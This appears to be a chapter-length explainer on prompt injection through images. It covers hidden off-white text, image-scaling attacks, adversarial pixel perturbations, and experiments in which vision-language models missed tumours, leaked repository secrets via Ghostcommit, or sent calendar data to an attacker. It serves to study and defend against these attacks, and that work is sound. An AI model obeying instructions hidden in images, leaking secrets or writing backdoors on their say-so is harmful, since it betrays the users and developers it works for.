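Re-encoding a picture to remove a hidden message can set off a decoder attack. It usually destroys a payload in the picture's lowest bits, but the software has to decode the original file first, and a malformed file does its damage at that moment. The iPhone component that FORCEDENTRY exploited was decoding a file disguised as a GIF so that it could save a new copy.

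## Written instructions in pictures that AI models follow

In October 2023, Riley Goodside, then a prompt engineer at Scale AI, posted a picture that looked like a blank white square. It contained an instruction in off-white letters to say nothing about the text and to mention a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora. When Goodside asked ChatGPT about the picture, it said it didn't know and mentioned the sale. OpenAI had started offering image input to ChatGPT users only weeks earlier. Greshake and colleagues had already built an example with instructions in an image, but Goodside's showed that a popular product would follow written instructions that people could not see.

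The square was a valid image file. The software decoded the pixels correctly and passed them to the model, which read the words and acted on them. The attacks on phones exploited a fault in a decoder, and a steganographic payload needs an extractor, but this image needed neither.

### Why a model may obey text in a picture

Developers train vision-language models to read text in pictures because users photograph letters, bills and error messages and often expect the model to act on the text. Someone who uploads a worksheet and types "answer question 3" is asking the model to follow an instruction printed in the picture. Training a model to ignore all such instructions would make it much less useful.

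The model therefore has to distinguish wanted instructions from unwanted ones, and its architecture doesn't do this, because the picture's vectors and the user's words enter one sequence. Chat software adds markers to show where the developer's instructions, the user's message and a tool's output begin, and developers train their models to give some of these more weight than others. But the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and they have this effect only because of the model's training.

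The markers also show who supplied the material, not who wrote it. When a user uploads a photograph, its vectors become part of the user's message, so a sentence on a shop sign in the background has the same marker as the user's question.

Since the mid-2000s, processors have let the operating system mark a region of memory as data. The processor then will not run anything stored there, whatever the bytes are. Attackers can get around this, for example by misusing code that the program already contains. A VLM has no equivalent way to mark a sentence in a picture as data so that the model cannot follow it as an instruction.

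### Why a model can read what people miss

Off-white letters on a white square are hard for a person to see, but the model works from colour values, in which the difference is plain. If faint letters change a patch's colour values *x* by a small amount *d*, multiplying by the patch encoder's matrix *E* gives

*E*(*x* + *d*) = *E x* + *E d*

so the vector changes too, however faint the letters are. The later layers may or may not pick up so small a change, which is why faint text works only some of the time.

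If the letters have exactly the same colour as the background, *d* is zero and the model has nothing to read. The "white text on a white background" described in reports must therefore be very slightly off white, at least in the pixels that reach the model.

Documents differ from pictures because software usually passes a document's characters to the model without their colour or size. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, Schneier describes an attack in which a researcher named Bargury hid 300 words of instructions for ChatGPT in a Google Drive file, using white text in a size-one font. If the software passed on only the characters, this formatting didn't affect what the model received. A screenshot of the same page would probably have been harmless, because letters one or two pixels high are illegible.

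### How size and contrast affect success

Text hidden in a photograph has to be faint enough for people to miss but clear enough for the model to read. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how these aims conflict. They added text to everyday photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old. The text told the model to output a fixed string of letters and not describe the picture, and an attempt succeeded if the model complied.

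The researchers first wrote the instructions in bright purple letters in the middle of the picture, with no effort to hide them. All twelve wordings worked at least 73% of the time, and two worked every time. The researchers then took the eight best wordings and shrank the letters. At the smallest size, none of 800 attempts succeeded. Letters twice that size worked 10% of the time, and letters three times that size worked 38% of the time.

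To make the text less visible, Nagaraja and colleagues used another AI model to divide each photograph into regions, and favoured large, even ones such as pavement or water. Some positions in the frame also worked better than others. The researchers then tried several ways of matching the letters to the background.

| How they coloured the letters | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| Each pixel of a letter blended with the pixel behind it | 10% |
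| Each letter matched to the patch behind it, all text in one region | 19% |
| Each letter matched to the patch behind it, text spread over several regions | 25% |
| One colour for all letters, close to the region's average | 41% |
| The same single colour, with extra words naming the objects in the picture | 64% |

The best-hidden text succeeded least often, probably because blending each pixel broke up the outlines of the letters. Using a single colour kept the outlines intact. In the most successful version, the letters were slightly brighter than the region's average. When they had exactly the average colour, the success rate fell from 64% to 18%. It stayed above zero presumably because even smooth pavement varies slightly from pixel to pixel, so letters of a uniform colour still stand out against it.

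The increase from 41% to 64% came from wording alone. Colour, position and brightness stayed the same, so the model must have been able to read the text in many of the cases where it did not follow the instruction. This kind of attack requires legible text, but legibility is not enough for it to succeed.

The 64% result is weaker than it sounds. Nagaraja and colleagues sent each picture without a user request, so the hidden sentence was the model's only instruction, and following it did not require disobeying a user. They also did not have people judge how visible the text was. They expect the method to work on other models but tested only one.

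*Reading Between the Pixels*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, covers four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and supports the earlier point about text size. Instructions in a 6-pixel font almost never worked, and medium sizes worked better than the largest. Heavy distortions, such as strong blur or noise, cut the success rate by 34% to 96%. Rotating the text halved the success rate against Mistral-Large-3 but made no difference against GPT-4o.

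The study also measured how much of the typed sentence's meaning was lost in the picture. A separate model converted the sentence and the picture into one vector each, and the distance between the vectors served as the measure. The attack worked less often as the distance increased, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 for the four models (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

Legibility also depends on the software around a model, which may shrink the picture first. By Anthropic's resizing figures, a 16-pixel font in a 3840×2160 screenshot shrinks to about 6 pixels for older Claude models, the size that almost never worked, and to nearly 11 for recent ones. Higher resolution helps a model read small print, including text that someone has planted. Shrinking does not always protect the model, because an attacker can prepare a picture in which text appears only after resizing.

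### Scans with a false diagnosis written on them

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether text could make a model overlook cancer. They collected images from 18 patients, each with a clearly visible and confirmed tumour. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and microscope images of stained tissue. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template that included a line for anything abnormal.

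In an attack, the model also received an instruction to name the organ but report it as healthy. Clusmann and colleagues delivered this instruction as typed text next to the image, as text within the image, or as text in an earlier image in the same conversation. The text in images was large and clear, tiny, or dark grey on black, which looks like the empty border of an ordinary scan. A doctor then checked every answer.

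The study covered 594 attacks on four models that were current in mid-2024. The models sometimes missed tumours even without an attack, so the attack success rate counts only the increase in missed tumours.

| Model | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
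| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

These results are more convincing than those with GPT-4-turbo in one respect, because the models had a real request from a user and the injected text worked against it. GPT-4o went from missing about one tumour in five to missing nearly nine in ten. The exact percentages are less certain because they come from only 18 images, and three answers about the same scan are not independent.

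Hiding the text made little difference to GPT-4o and Reka Core, but with the Claude models, dark grey text worked much less well than clear text. Claude 3 missed 69% of tumours with clear text, 14% with dark grey text and 35% with no attack. It had probably not read the grey text, and the gap between 14% and 35% may just reflect the small number of images.

Typed instructions were generally about as harmful as instructions in the image. The image therefore gave the attacker another way to deliver instructions, which a busy doctor might not notice, but no extra influence over the model. Putting the text in an earlier image was less effective overall.

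An attacker would need to alter the image before the model received it. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that this could happen at an outside radiology practice, on a disc a patient brings, or through a malicious browser extension on a hospital computer. Someone with that access could also erase the tumour from the scan, but adding a line of text takes much less skill and leaves the scan itself looking unaltered to a radiologist.

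In a follow-up with two of the same researchers, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models on 100 video clips of operations. They asked questions such as whether there was bleeding or whether a needle was visible. With misleading text on screen throughout, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of the four, fell from 80% to 50%. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 24%, and Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 16%. Text that appeared only early in the clip reduced accuracy less. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally warned that the text did not match the video.

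Zhang and colleagues also disguised the text as the device information that surgical screens normally show. The disguised text and an obvious caption each cut o4-mini-high's accuracy on clips with bleeding from 80% to 50%. The disguised text affected the other models less. An attacker may not need invisible letters in a picture where people expect writing and have stopped reading it.

### Whether following text counts as execution

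An ordinary sentence in a picture can work on AI models from competing companies, and its author does not need to know how the models are built. Clusmann and colleagues used the same plain instruction against products from three companies. Machine code, by contrast, works only on the kind of processor it was written for, and a decoder exploit often works only on particular versions of one program.

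The attacker pays for this with uncertainty, though repetition can make up for a lot of it. If each attempt works with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an image's instructions work in 2% of attempts and 100 different users' agents open it, there is an 87% chance that at least one agent will follow them. The true figure may be lower, since real attempts are not fully independent and a model that recognises a trick once will tend to recognise it again. Still, a success rate that would make a computer program useless can be good enough for someone who posts a picture where many agents will find it.

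A sceptic can object that none of this is execution. The model reads a request and may refuse it, as a person may, so the attacker has persuaded the model rather than run code. On this view, writing in a picture resembles a fake sign-in page, which also works only if someone believes it.

When Clusmann and colleagues added a sentence about upholding high ethical standards to the user's prompt, the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 fell from 65% to 28%. The reminder did not significantly help the other three models. An appeal to ethics would not change how a processor runs a program, so the Claude result suggests that the model interprets written instructions rather than executing them like code.

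The surgical videos fit it even better, because text such as "No bleeding detected" is a false statement and contains no instruction. Zhang and colleagues had the models assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on every step without the false text, but adding it lowered accuracy to between 70% and 87% on the separate steps and to 70% on the final verdict. They concluded that the text had disrupted the models' perception and had not merely overridden the answer. They may be right, but the models had read the false statement before they wrote the first step, and may have made the steps fit a verdict they were already going to give. The test also used only ten clips with bleeding.

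Other results are hard to describe as persuasion. GPT-4-turbo followed an instruction in a photograph to write out a meaningless string of letters, which contained no claim to believe. Some models in the cancer study reported no abnormality but added that they had ignored one as instructed, so they evidently did not believe the organ was healthy. The study counted such answers as harmless because the models disclosed the instruction they were following.

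"Persuasion" therefore covers two effects. A model that carries out an instruction from a picture has acted on an active payload, even if it could have refused. If it instead accepts a false caption, it has received bad information, and the comparison with a deceived person is fair. Both effects may be equally harmful in a hospital.

This objection is much weaker for agents. The model may not follow the instructions in the picture, but if it does, the surrounding software carries out the resulting request as reliably as it would for any other program. An attack that begins by persuading the model can therefore end in execution, within the limits of the agent's tools.

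### Agents that come across pictures by themselves

Goodside uploaded the white square to ChatGPT as a demonstration. A real victim would have no reason to knowingly upload such a picture, so an attacker has to put it where an agent will find it.

Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* discusses a report by the browser company Brave on AI browsers, which can read web pages and take actions for their users. Brave found that instructions invisible to the user could reach the model through a screenshot of a page, and that Comet, made by the AI company Perplexity, was among the vulnerable products. Brave competes with Comet, so it had an interest in the result, but it is right that the agent may be able to act in a bank or email account if the user is signed in. Brave warned that asking for a summary of a Reddit post could lead to an attacker stealing money or private data.

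A picture containing written instructions can also reach an AI model through a repository, the shared folder in which programmers keep a software project's files. DeepKeep, a company that sells AI security products, reported such an attack in 2026 and named it InkJect. It found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed instructions in near-white or distorted text. Davison (2026) covered the attack for the news site IT-Online in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*.

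In the scenario that IT-Online describes, the attacker places the picture in a public repository. A programmer then asks an AI model to add a feature to a program, using that repository as an example. The model fetches the picture along with the rest of the repository and may write a hidden weakness, such as a backdoor, into the new code. The attack requires the programmer to choose the attacker's repository, but not to open the picture.

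### Ghostcommit

The most detailed test of a picture-based attack on coding agents came from the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City. On 11 July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga published *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it*, which describes the attack they call Ghostcommit.

The attack begins with a pull request, a proposal to change a software project. The request contains a PNG image and a text file of conventions for AI agents, a kind of file many projects now have. The text file looks harmless and refers agents to the image for details. The image contains written instructions to copy the project's secrets, such as passwords and access keys, into the source code in disguised form.

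Projects often use AI tools to check pull requests. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта*, says that two of these tools, CodeRabbit and Bugbot, found nothing wrong with pull requests containing pictures with written instructions. CodeRabbit excludes images from its reviews by default. Even a picture with the words "malicious prompt injection" written on it was not flagged.

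The instructions then stay in the project until a developer asks a coding agent to do routine work. The agent reads the conventions, opens the PNG as instructed there, and follows the instructions in the image. In one test, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet, copied the whole file of secrets without an error. The developer sees the requested feature working and publishes the code, and the attacker reads the secrets from the public copy. The agent doesn't need permission to send anything over the internet, because the developer publishes the secrets along with the code.

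Text in the Ghostcommit picture could be perfectly legible because reviewers did not look at it, whereas Goodside's letters had to be invisible to people. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* quotes ASSET's disclosure: "Nobody looks at images." The picture served the same purpose as the PNG files in the StegoAd extensions, which kept malicious code out of the package that Microsoft's reviewers checked.

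The picture also depended on the conventions file. The agent opened the PNG because that file contained an instruction to do so, and agents treat such files as guidance from the project's owners. Without the file, an agent working on an unrelated feature might never have opened the picture. *GitInject* (2026) describes the same weakness in automated pipelines that run agents on pull requests. A configuration file proposed by a stranger can load as context with a higher priority, so the agent treats untrusted input as trusted guidance.

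ASSET tried the attack on several combinations of coding tool and model. Cursor and Google's Antigravity leaked the secrets with Claude Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, refused with every model ASSET tested in it. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), Sonnet read the same conventions in Claude Code and replied that leaking secrets would be inappropriate. Antipov reports another case in which Claude Opus wrote the secrets into the code, then detected the deception and deleted them.

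NSFOCUS, a security company, concluded that the design of the tools matters more than the alignment of the models, meaning how well their training makes them act as intended. The results show that the same model can behave very differently in different tools, but not that training is unimportant, because in Claude Code the model itself still refused. A coding tool gives the model its standing instructions and decides which files to trust, and either of these could have made the model more likely to refuse.

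NSFOCUS also calls Ghostcommit the first practical attack to combine instructions in images with tampering in the software supply chain. InkJect arguably fits that description too, and Davison had reported on it nine days earlier.

For the attack to work outside a laboratory, somebody has to accept the pull request. ASSET looked at 6,480 pull requests in 300 of the most active public repositories and found that 73% of those accepted had received no substantive review from a person or a program. Many of those changes presumably came from the projects' regular developers, whom colleagues trust, and a newcomer's changes are likely to get more attention, so the 73% figure is not a stranger's chance of success. The secrets also have to be on the computer where the agent works, and the developer has to publish the new code without noticing the addition.

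Antipov writes that ASSET told the makers of the affected tools about the attack before publishing it. Claude Code's refusals in these tests do not mean that it is immune to planted instructions. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that used text spread through a library's source code, with no picture, to get both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to run an attacker's code while they were checking that library for security problems.

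## Text that appears only when a picture is resized

The software around an AI model often shrinks a large picture before the model receives it. Shrinking discards information in a predictable way, so someone who knows the method can make a picture that shows the user a landscape at full size but shows the model a written instruction once it is shrunk. Researchers call this an image-scaling attack.

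### How shrinking can change what a picture shows

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies some pixels and ignores the rest. To shrink a picture to a quarter of its width and height, the software divides it into blocks of 4×4 pixels and keeps one pixel from each. A 1024×1024 picture becomes a 256×256 one, made up entirely of 65,536 pixels from the original. The other 93.75% of the original pixels could be any colour without changing the small picture.

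Suppose the large picture is plain light grey, with every pixel at brightness 200. An attacker writes a sentence in black on a grey square of 256×256 pixels, then copies each black pixel to the spot in the large picture that the software will sample when shrinking it. If the letters cover a fifth of the small square, the attacker changes about 13,100 pixels, or 1.25% of the large picture. At full size, these pixels are isolated dark dots on grey. Shrinking removes the grey pixels between them, so the dots join into solid black letters.

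On plain grey, a person might still notice something, because the dots lower the average brightness in the area of the letters from 200 to 187.5. An attacker would do better with a textured or partly dark photograph and weaker contrast than black on grey.

*Sampling* means taking values at regular intervals, and *aliasing* is the appearance of false patterns when there are too few samples. If a picture consists of alternating black and white stripes one pixel wide, every fourth column has the same colour, so shrinking the picture by keeping only those columns makes it entirely black or entirely white. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, a sample every four pixels can capture only patterns that repeat every eight pixels or more, and finer detail turns into false patterns. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues describe image-scaling attacks as "targeted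 aliasing", because the attacker chooses the fine detail so that it turns into a particular picture.

### Finding the smallest change

Let *S* be the original large picture, *T* the small picture that the attacker wants the model to receive, and Δ the change to the large picture. The attacker has to solve this problem:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*‖∞ ≤ ε

The first part adds up the squares of all the changes, so a low total means the picture still resembles the original. Under the condition, no value in the shrunken picture may differ from the target by more than a small tolerance ε. Every value in the altered picture must also stay between 0 and 255.

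Standard scaling methods make this easy for a computer to solve, because each pixel of the small picture is a weighted average of pixels in the large one. Suppose a small pixel has to change by *t*, and the large pixels that contribute to it have weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. If those pixels affect no other small pixel, the cheapest change to the *i*th of them is

δᵢ = *t* · *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …)

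With nearest-neighbour scaling, one pixel in each block of sixteen has a weight of 1 and changes by *t*, while the other fifteen stay the same. If the software averages all sixteen pixels equally, each has a weight of 1/16 and the formula gives a change of *t* for each. The text is then as visible in the large picture as in the small one, so the attack fails to hide it.

Two common methods, bilinear and bicubic scaling, lie between these extremes. In their basic forms, bilinear scaling uses a window two pixels wide and bicubic scaling one four pixels wide, and the pixels near the centre of the window count most. Quiring and colleagues show that the share *r* of pixels that affect the result has an upper limit:

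*r* ≤ σ² / β²

Here σ is the width of the window and β is the factor by which each side of the picture shrinks. If the limit is above 1, the windows overlap and every pixel can affect the resized picture.

| Method | Window width in pixels | Largest share of pixels used when shrinking by 4 | When shrinking by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
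| Bicubic, fixed window | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| Area averaging | Same as the factor | 100% | 100% |

An attacker can reduce the share of pixels that affect the resized picture by starting with a larger original. Anti-aliasing prevents this by calculating each new pixel from a wider window of original pixels as the reduction factor grows, so that every original pixel contributes to the result.

Software libraries differ in whether they widen the window of pixels they sample when shrinking a picture further. Quiring and colleagues examined three libraries that AI developers commonly used. OpenCV and TensorFlow had fixed windows for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, whereas Pillow widened the window for everything except nearest neighbour. They then showed attack pictures to 36 people. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, most people missed the hidden picture once the scaling factor exceeded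 five. For Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, the participants noticed it every time.

Wider windows therefore mostly make the attack harder to hide. The attacks on Pillow still usually produced the target picture after shrinking, but they had to alter the original so much that the changes were visible. Quiring and colleagues also designed new attacks specifically for area averaging, which all produced the target but visibly damaged the original.

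### Attacks on image classifiers

An early account, *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), set three conditions for a successful attack. The picture must shrink to the image the attacker chose, look meaningful to a person at full size, and mean something different at each size. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues automated the search for such pictures. They misled image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, although the companies did not disclose their scaling methods or picture sizes. They also got web browsers to display different pictures after scaling.

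These attacks mainly targeted classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "dog". Many classifiers accept only one size. VGG19, a standard one, takes 224×224 pixels, so a photograph 1,120 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of five. The attacker does not need to know how the classifier works. In an example from Quiring and colleagues, a photograph of a cat became a photograph of a dog when TensorFlow shrank it, so a classifier that answered "dog" would be correct about the picture it received.

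Researchers soon found other uses for the method. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applies it to training data, so a person who checks the full-size pictures will not see what the model learns from. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, showed that one file can produce entirely different pictures when software resizes it to two different sizes. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) includes an "overlay" version, in which shrinking the picture replaces only part of the scene. This version would suit an attacker who wants to add a few lines of text over a photograph.

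These attacks stayed in the laboratory for some time. In a press release from TU Braunschweig (2020), Konrad Rieck, one of Quiring's co-authors, said that nobody had yet reported a real attack. The worst result in most of these experiments was a wrong label, which matters in a security camera or a content filter but can't leak anyone's data.

### The Trail of Bits demonstrations

In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits used the method to deliver written instructions to products built on vision-language models. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* reports successful attacks on these products:

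- Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for Google's Gemini models
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line program
- Vertex AI Studio, a Google site for developers, with a Gemini model behind it
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

The researchers first had to find out how each product shrank pictures, because libraries implement even the same method differently. They used test pictures such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which each method distorts in its own way.

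In the most fully explained example, the text is in a dark part of a photograph. The attacker brightens the pixels that bicubic scaling weights most heavily, which turns the background red when the software shrinks the picture. The attacker leaves the pixels that will form the letters largely alone, so the letters stay black and stand out against the red.

The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI with Zapier, a service that connects applications such as calendars and email. A user uploaded a picture that looked harmless, but shrinking it revealed an instruction. The model followed the instruction, and Zapier sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

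The user had no easy way to notice this. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that people who work on a command line may never see the rescaled picture. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong version.

### Google's response

The theft also depended on a setting that marked Zapier as trusted, so Gemini CLI approved every request to Zapier without asking the user. The researchers had connected Zapier with what they describe as its default configuration, which included this setting.

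AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of a news report, states that Google did not accept this as a security vulnerability in the tool's default configuration, because users have to override safety settings before the attack can work. The two accounts can both be true. Gemini CLI may ask for confirmation by default, while the standard way of connecting Zapier turns this off. Someone who copied that configuration might not have realised they were making a security decision.

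Google's argument deals well with the calendar theft, but not with the hidden text. Even with confirmation turned on, the model would have received an instruction that the user could not see. Confirmation would only have given the user a chance to stop the email. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often the models followed the hidden instructions.

The abstract of a later talk at Black Hat Europe 2025, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, extends the idea to other automatic processing, including dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, and changes to audio. The same trick might work with any step that changes the input after the user has seen or heard it.

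### Tests on newer models

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, tried to automate the attack against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their program starts with random changes to a large picture, then adjusts them based on the model's answers. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, but the results give 87% and 91% for two versions of the search. The simpler version took 23 rounds on average but sent the model only about 12 requests per attempt, even though each round should need one. The rates for successful attacks are also identical to the rates for unintended answers of any kind. The study tested only 20 pictures and one model, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would obey an instruction hidden this way.

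A larger study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), covers models from 2026. The researchers made 300 pictures of 512×512 pixels and shrank them before giving them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus and the older GPT-4o. They asked each model to describe the picture and any text in it. An attack succeeded if the model reported the hidden instruction after shrinking but not at full size.

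The models' average success rate at reading the text was 58.75% at 64×64 pixels, about 18% at 128×128, 7% at 224×224 and below 6% at 336×336. The question encouraged the models to look for text, and these figures do not measure whether they obeyed it. The researchers chose 64×64 as a deliberately harsh test and did not assume that commercial products shrink pictures that far.

These pictures work differently from those of Trail of Bits. An image generator drew scenes full of fine texture, such as foliage or woven cloth, and arranged the light and dark areas to roughly form letters. At full size, the texture distracts from the letters, but shrinking the picture smooths the texture away and leaves the letters. No particular pixels carry the message, so averaging does not remove it. In a separate test on another model, area averaging barely changed the success rate, from 68% to 67%. A person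 who squinted at such a picture might well read the text too, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that people can't see it.

They also put the pictures on web pages and had agents use those pages. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 68% of runs, compared with 37% in the baseline, but took a relevant harmful action in only 4%, compared with 2.3%. GPT-4o took such an action in 3.7% of runs, compared with 1.7%. Over 300 pictures, the differences in harmful actions amount to five or six runs for each model.

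The classic attack is also harder against models that accept larger pictures. By Anthropic's figures, a screenshot 3,840 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of about 1.5 for recent Claude models. At that factor, even a two-pixel bilinear window covers the whole picture, so hidden text would probably show. For older Claude models the factor is 2.6, and the same window would cover at most 57% of the pixels. To reach a factor of five with a recent model, an attacker would need a picture nearly 13,000 pixels wide, which a service can refuse. GPT-6 Astra's default setting does not shrink most pictures.

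Whatever a model's own limits, an application may shrink a picture before sending it on. Trail of Bits suggests that these attacks may have more impact on phones and other small devices, where software more often resizes pictures to a fixed size and the standard tools include weaker scaling methods.

### Between hiding and showing

Lohn describes the second picture as "steganographically hidden", which is accurate for the user. But a message in the lowest bits of a photograph is also hidden from the model unless something extracts it. In an image-scaling attack, the resizing software extracts the second picture. Unlike Perrun's author, the attacker does not have to install an extractor, because the resizing software is already part of the product. That software has no memory fault, unlike the decoders that NSO exploited, and its output is only a smaller picture. The model is the interpreter,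 and it receives the payload as legible text. From then on, the attack is as uncertain as any other that relies on written instructions.

The concealment is also fragile. It uses no secret key, so anyone who shrinks the file in the same way can read the message. Goodside's off-white letters could work with any software that preserved the faint contrast, but a picture made for one scaling method and size may show only its harmless scene, or a smear, under another. JPEG compression may also blur the isolated bright or dark pixels that carry the message. Investigators can't rely on opening the file in a viewer to see what the model received. They also need to know how the product resized the picture at the time.

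## Pixel changes computed to steer a model

Off-white letters and image-scaling attacks work because the model ends up reading a sentence, but a picture can also steer an AI model without containing any words. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed to alter a model's output. In a picture, it usually looks like faint grain, whatever the picture's size. To compute it, the attacker starts from the output they want and works backwards through the model to the pixels.

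Researchers first used perturbations to make classifiers choose the wrong label. A VLM writes text, so an attacker can try to make it write a particular sentence or a request to one of an agent's tools.

### The optimisation problem

Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on whenever someone asks about a picture *x*. The attacker adds a change *δ* to the picture and measures how far the model still is from giving that answer to a user's question *q*:

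*L*(*δ*, *q*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x* + *δ*, *q*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the next token, as in the earlier formula for VLMs. If the answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.9, *L* is about 7.7, and the model would write the whole answer about once in 2,200 attempts. If all three probabilities rise to 0.99, *L* falls to 0.03 and the model writes the answer 97% of the time. The attacker therefore has to solve this problem:

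minimise Σ *L*(*δ*, *q*) over many questions *q*, subject to ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

The symbol ‖*δ*‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single colour value, and *ε* is the limit on it. Papers often write the limit as a fraction, such as 8/255, which means no value may change by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The attacker adds up *L* over many questions because they rarely know what the victim will ask.

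Developers train a model by computing a gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusting the weights and repeating. An attacker who has the weights can use the same software but keep the weights fixed and adjust the picture. Every step from pixels to probabilities, including the vision encoder, is arithmetic, so the software can trace the gradient back to each colour value. The attacker moves each value slightly in the direction that lowers *L*, cuts back any change larger than *ε*, and computes the gradient again. Words are harder to optimise because they can't be changed in such small steps.

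Small changes can have a large effect because they add up. In the patch encoder described earlier, each number in a patch's vector is a weighted sum of 588 colour values. If all the weights have the same size *a*, with mixed signs, random noise of *ε* per value typically shifts the sum by about √588 · *aε*, or 24*aε*, because most of the changes cancel. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the shift is 588*aε*. The later layers are more complicated than a weighted sum, so the attacker has to recalculate after every step.

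### No stored message

A perturbation and a steganographic payload can both look like faint noise, but only steganography stores a message for an extractor to recover. To make a perturbation, the attacker searches for pixel changes that make one model likely to produce the tokens of *y*, without storing those tokens in the picture. Many different perturbations could have this effect.

No extractor can therefore recover the sentence from the pixels alone. Someone with the right model can give it the picture and read the model's output, but a different model may just describe the photograph.

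### The first attacks through VLMs

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, attacked two small open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. They first tried writing the instruction on the picture, but this did not work on either model. They also tried to find a picture whose vectors matched those of the typed instruction, but failed because of the *modality gap*: the parts that encode images and words come from different models and produce dissimilar vectors. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole picture into one vector, the space the language model uses for a single token.

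Optimising for the model's output instead of its vectors did work. In one version, the picture made the model's first answer a promise to follow a stated instruction from then on. Chat software feeds earlier answers back to the model, so the model read the instruction as part of the conversation and followed it. One picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate while still answering questions about the image. An altered sound recording made PandaGPT bring up Italy.

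The user could see the instruction in the first reply, so the attack was not well hidden. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit on the size of the pixel changes and gave individual examples without success rates.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured how well such attacks worked against a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA under strict limits. One kind of picture was meant to make the model output a fixed message recommending a malicious download, whatever the user asked. Another was meant to make it write a request to an email tool that would send the user's text to the attacker. For both attacks, they optimised the picture on 52,000 instructions and tested it on 1,000 others.

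A third kind of picture was meant to make the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. Writing thousands of sample answers based on this false claim would be hard, so the researchers typed the claim into the prompt and recorded the probabilities the model gave to each token. They then optimised a picture to produce the same probabilities without the typed claim.

| Largest change per colour value | Fixed sentence | Email request | Eiffel Tower in Rome |
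|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 steps | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8 steps | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16 steps | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32 steps | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85% |

Changing pixel brightness by four steps, which few people would notice, was enough to control the exact wording of an answer. Much larger changes were needed to make the model answer as if a false claim were true. The Eiffel Tower figures come from only 20 questions, but the successful answers did more than repeat the claim that the tower is in Rome. When asked which river runs beside it, the model named the Tiber.

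The email results show that the model wrote a correctly formed request, not that anyone's data left a computer, since the assistant with the email tool was hypothetical.

Bailey and colleagues also tried changing only part of the picture, since an attacker may control only one image on a web page that an agent screenshots. A square covering 7% of the pixels produced the fixed sentence 95% of the time if it stayed in one place. If its position varied, it had to cover about half the picture. *MIP against Agent* (2025) later used such patches against agents that operate a computer, and the patches worked with user requests and screen layouts that had not been part of the optimisation.

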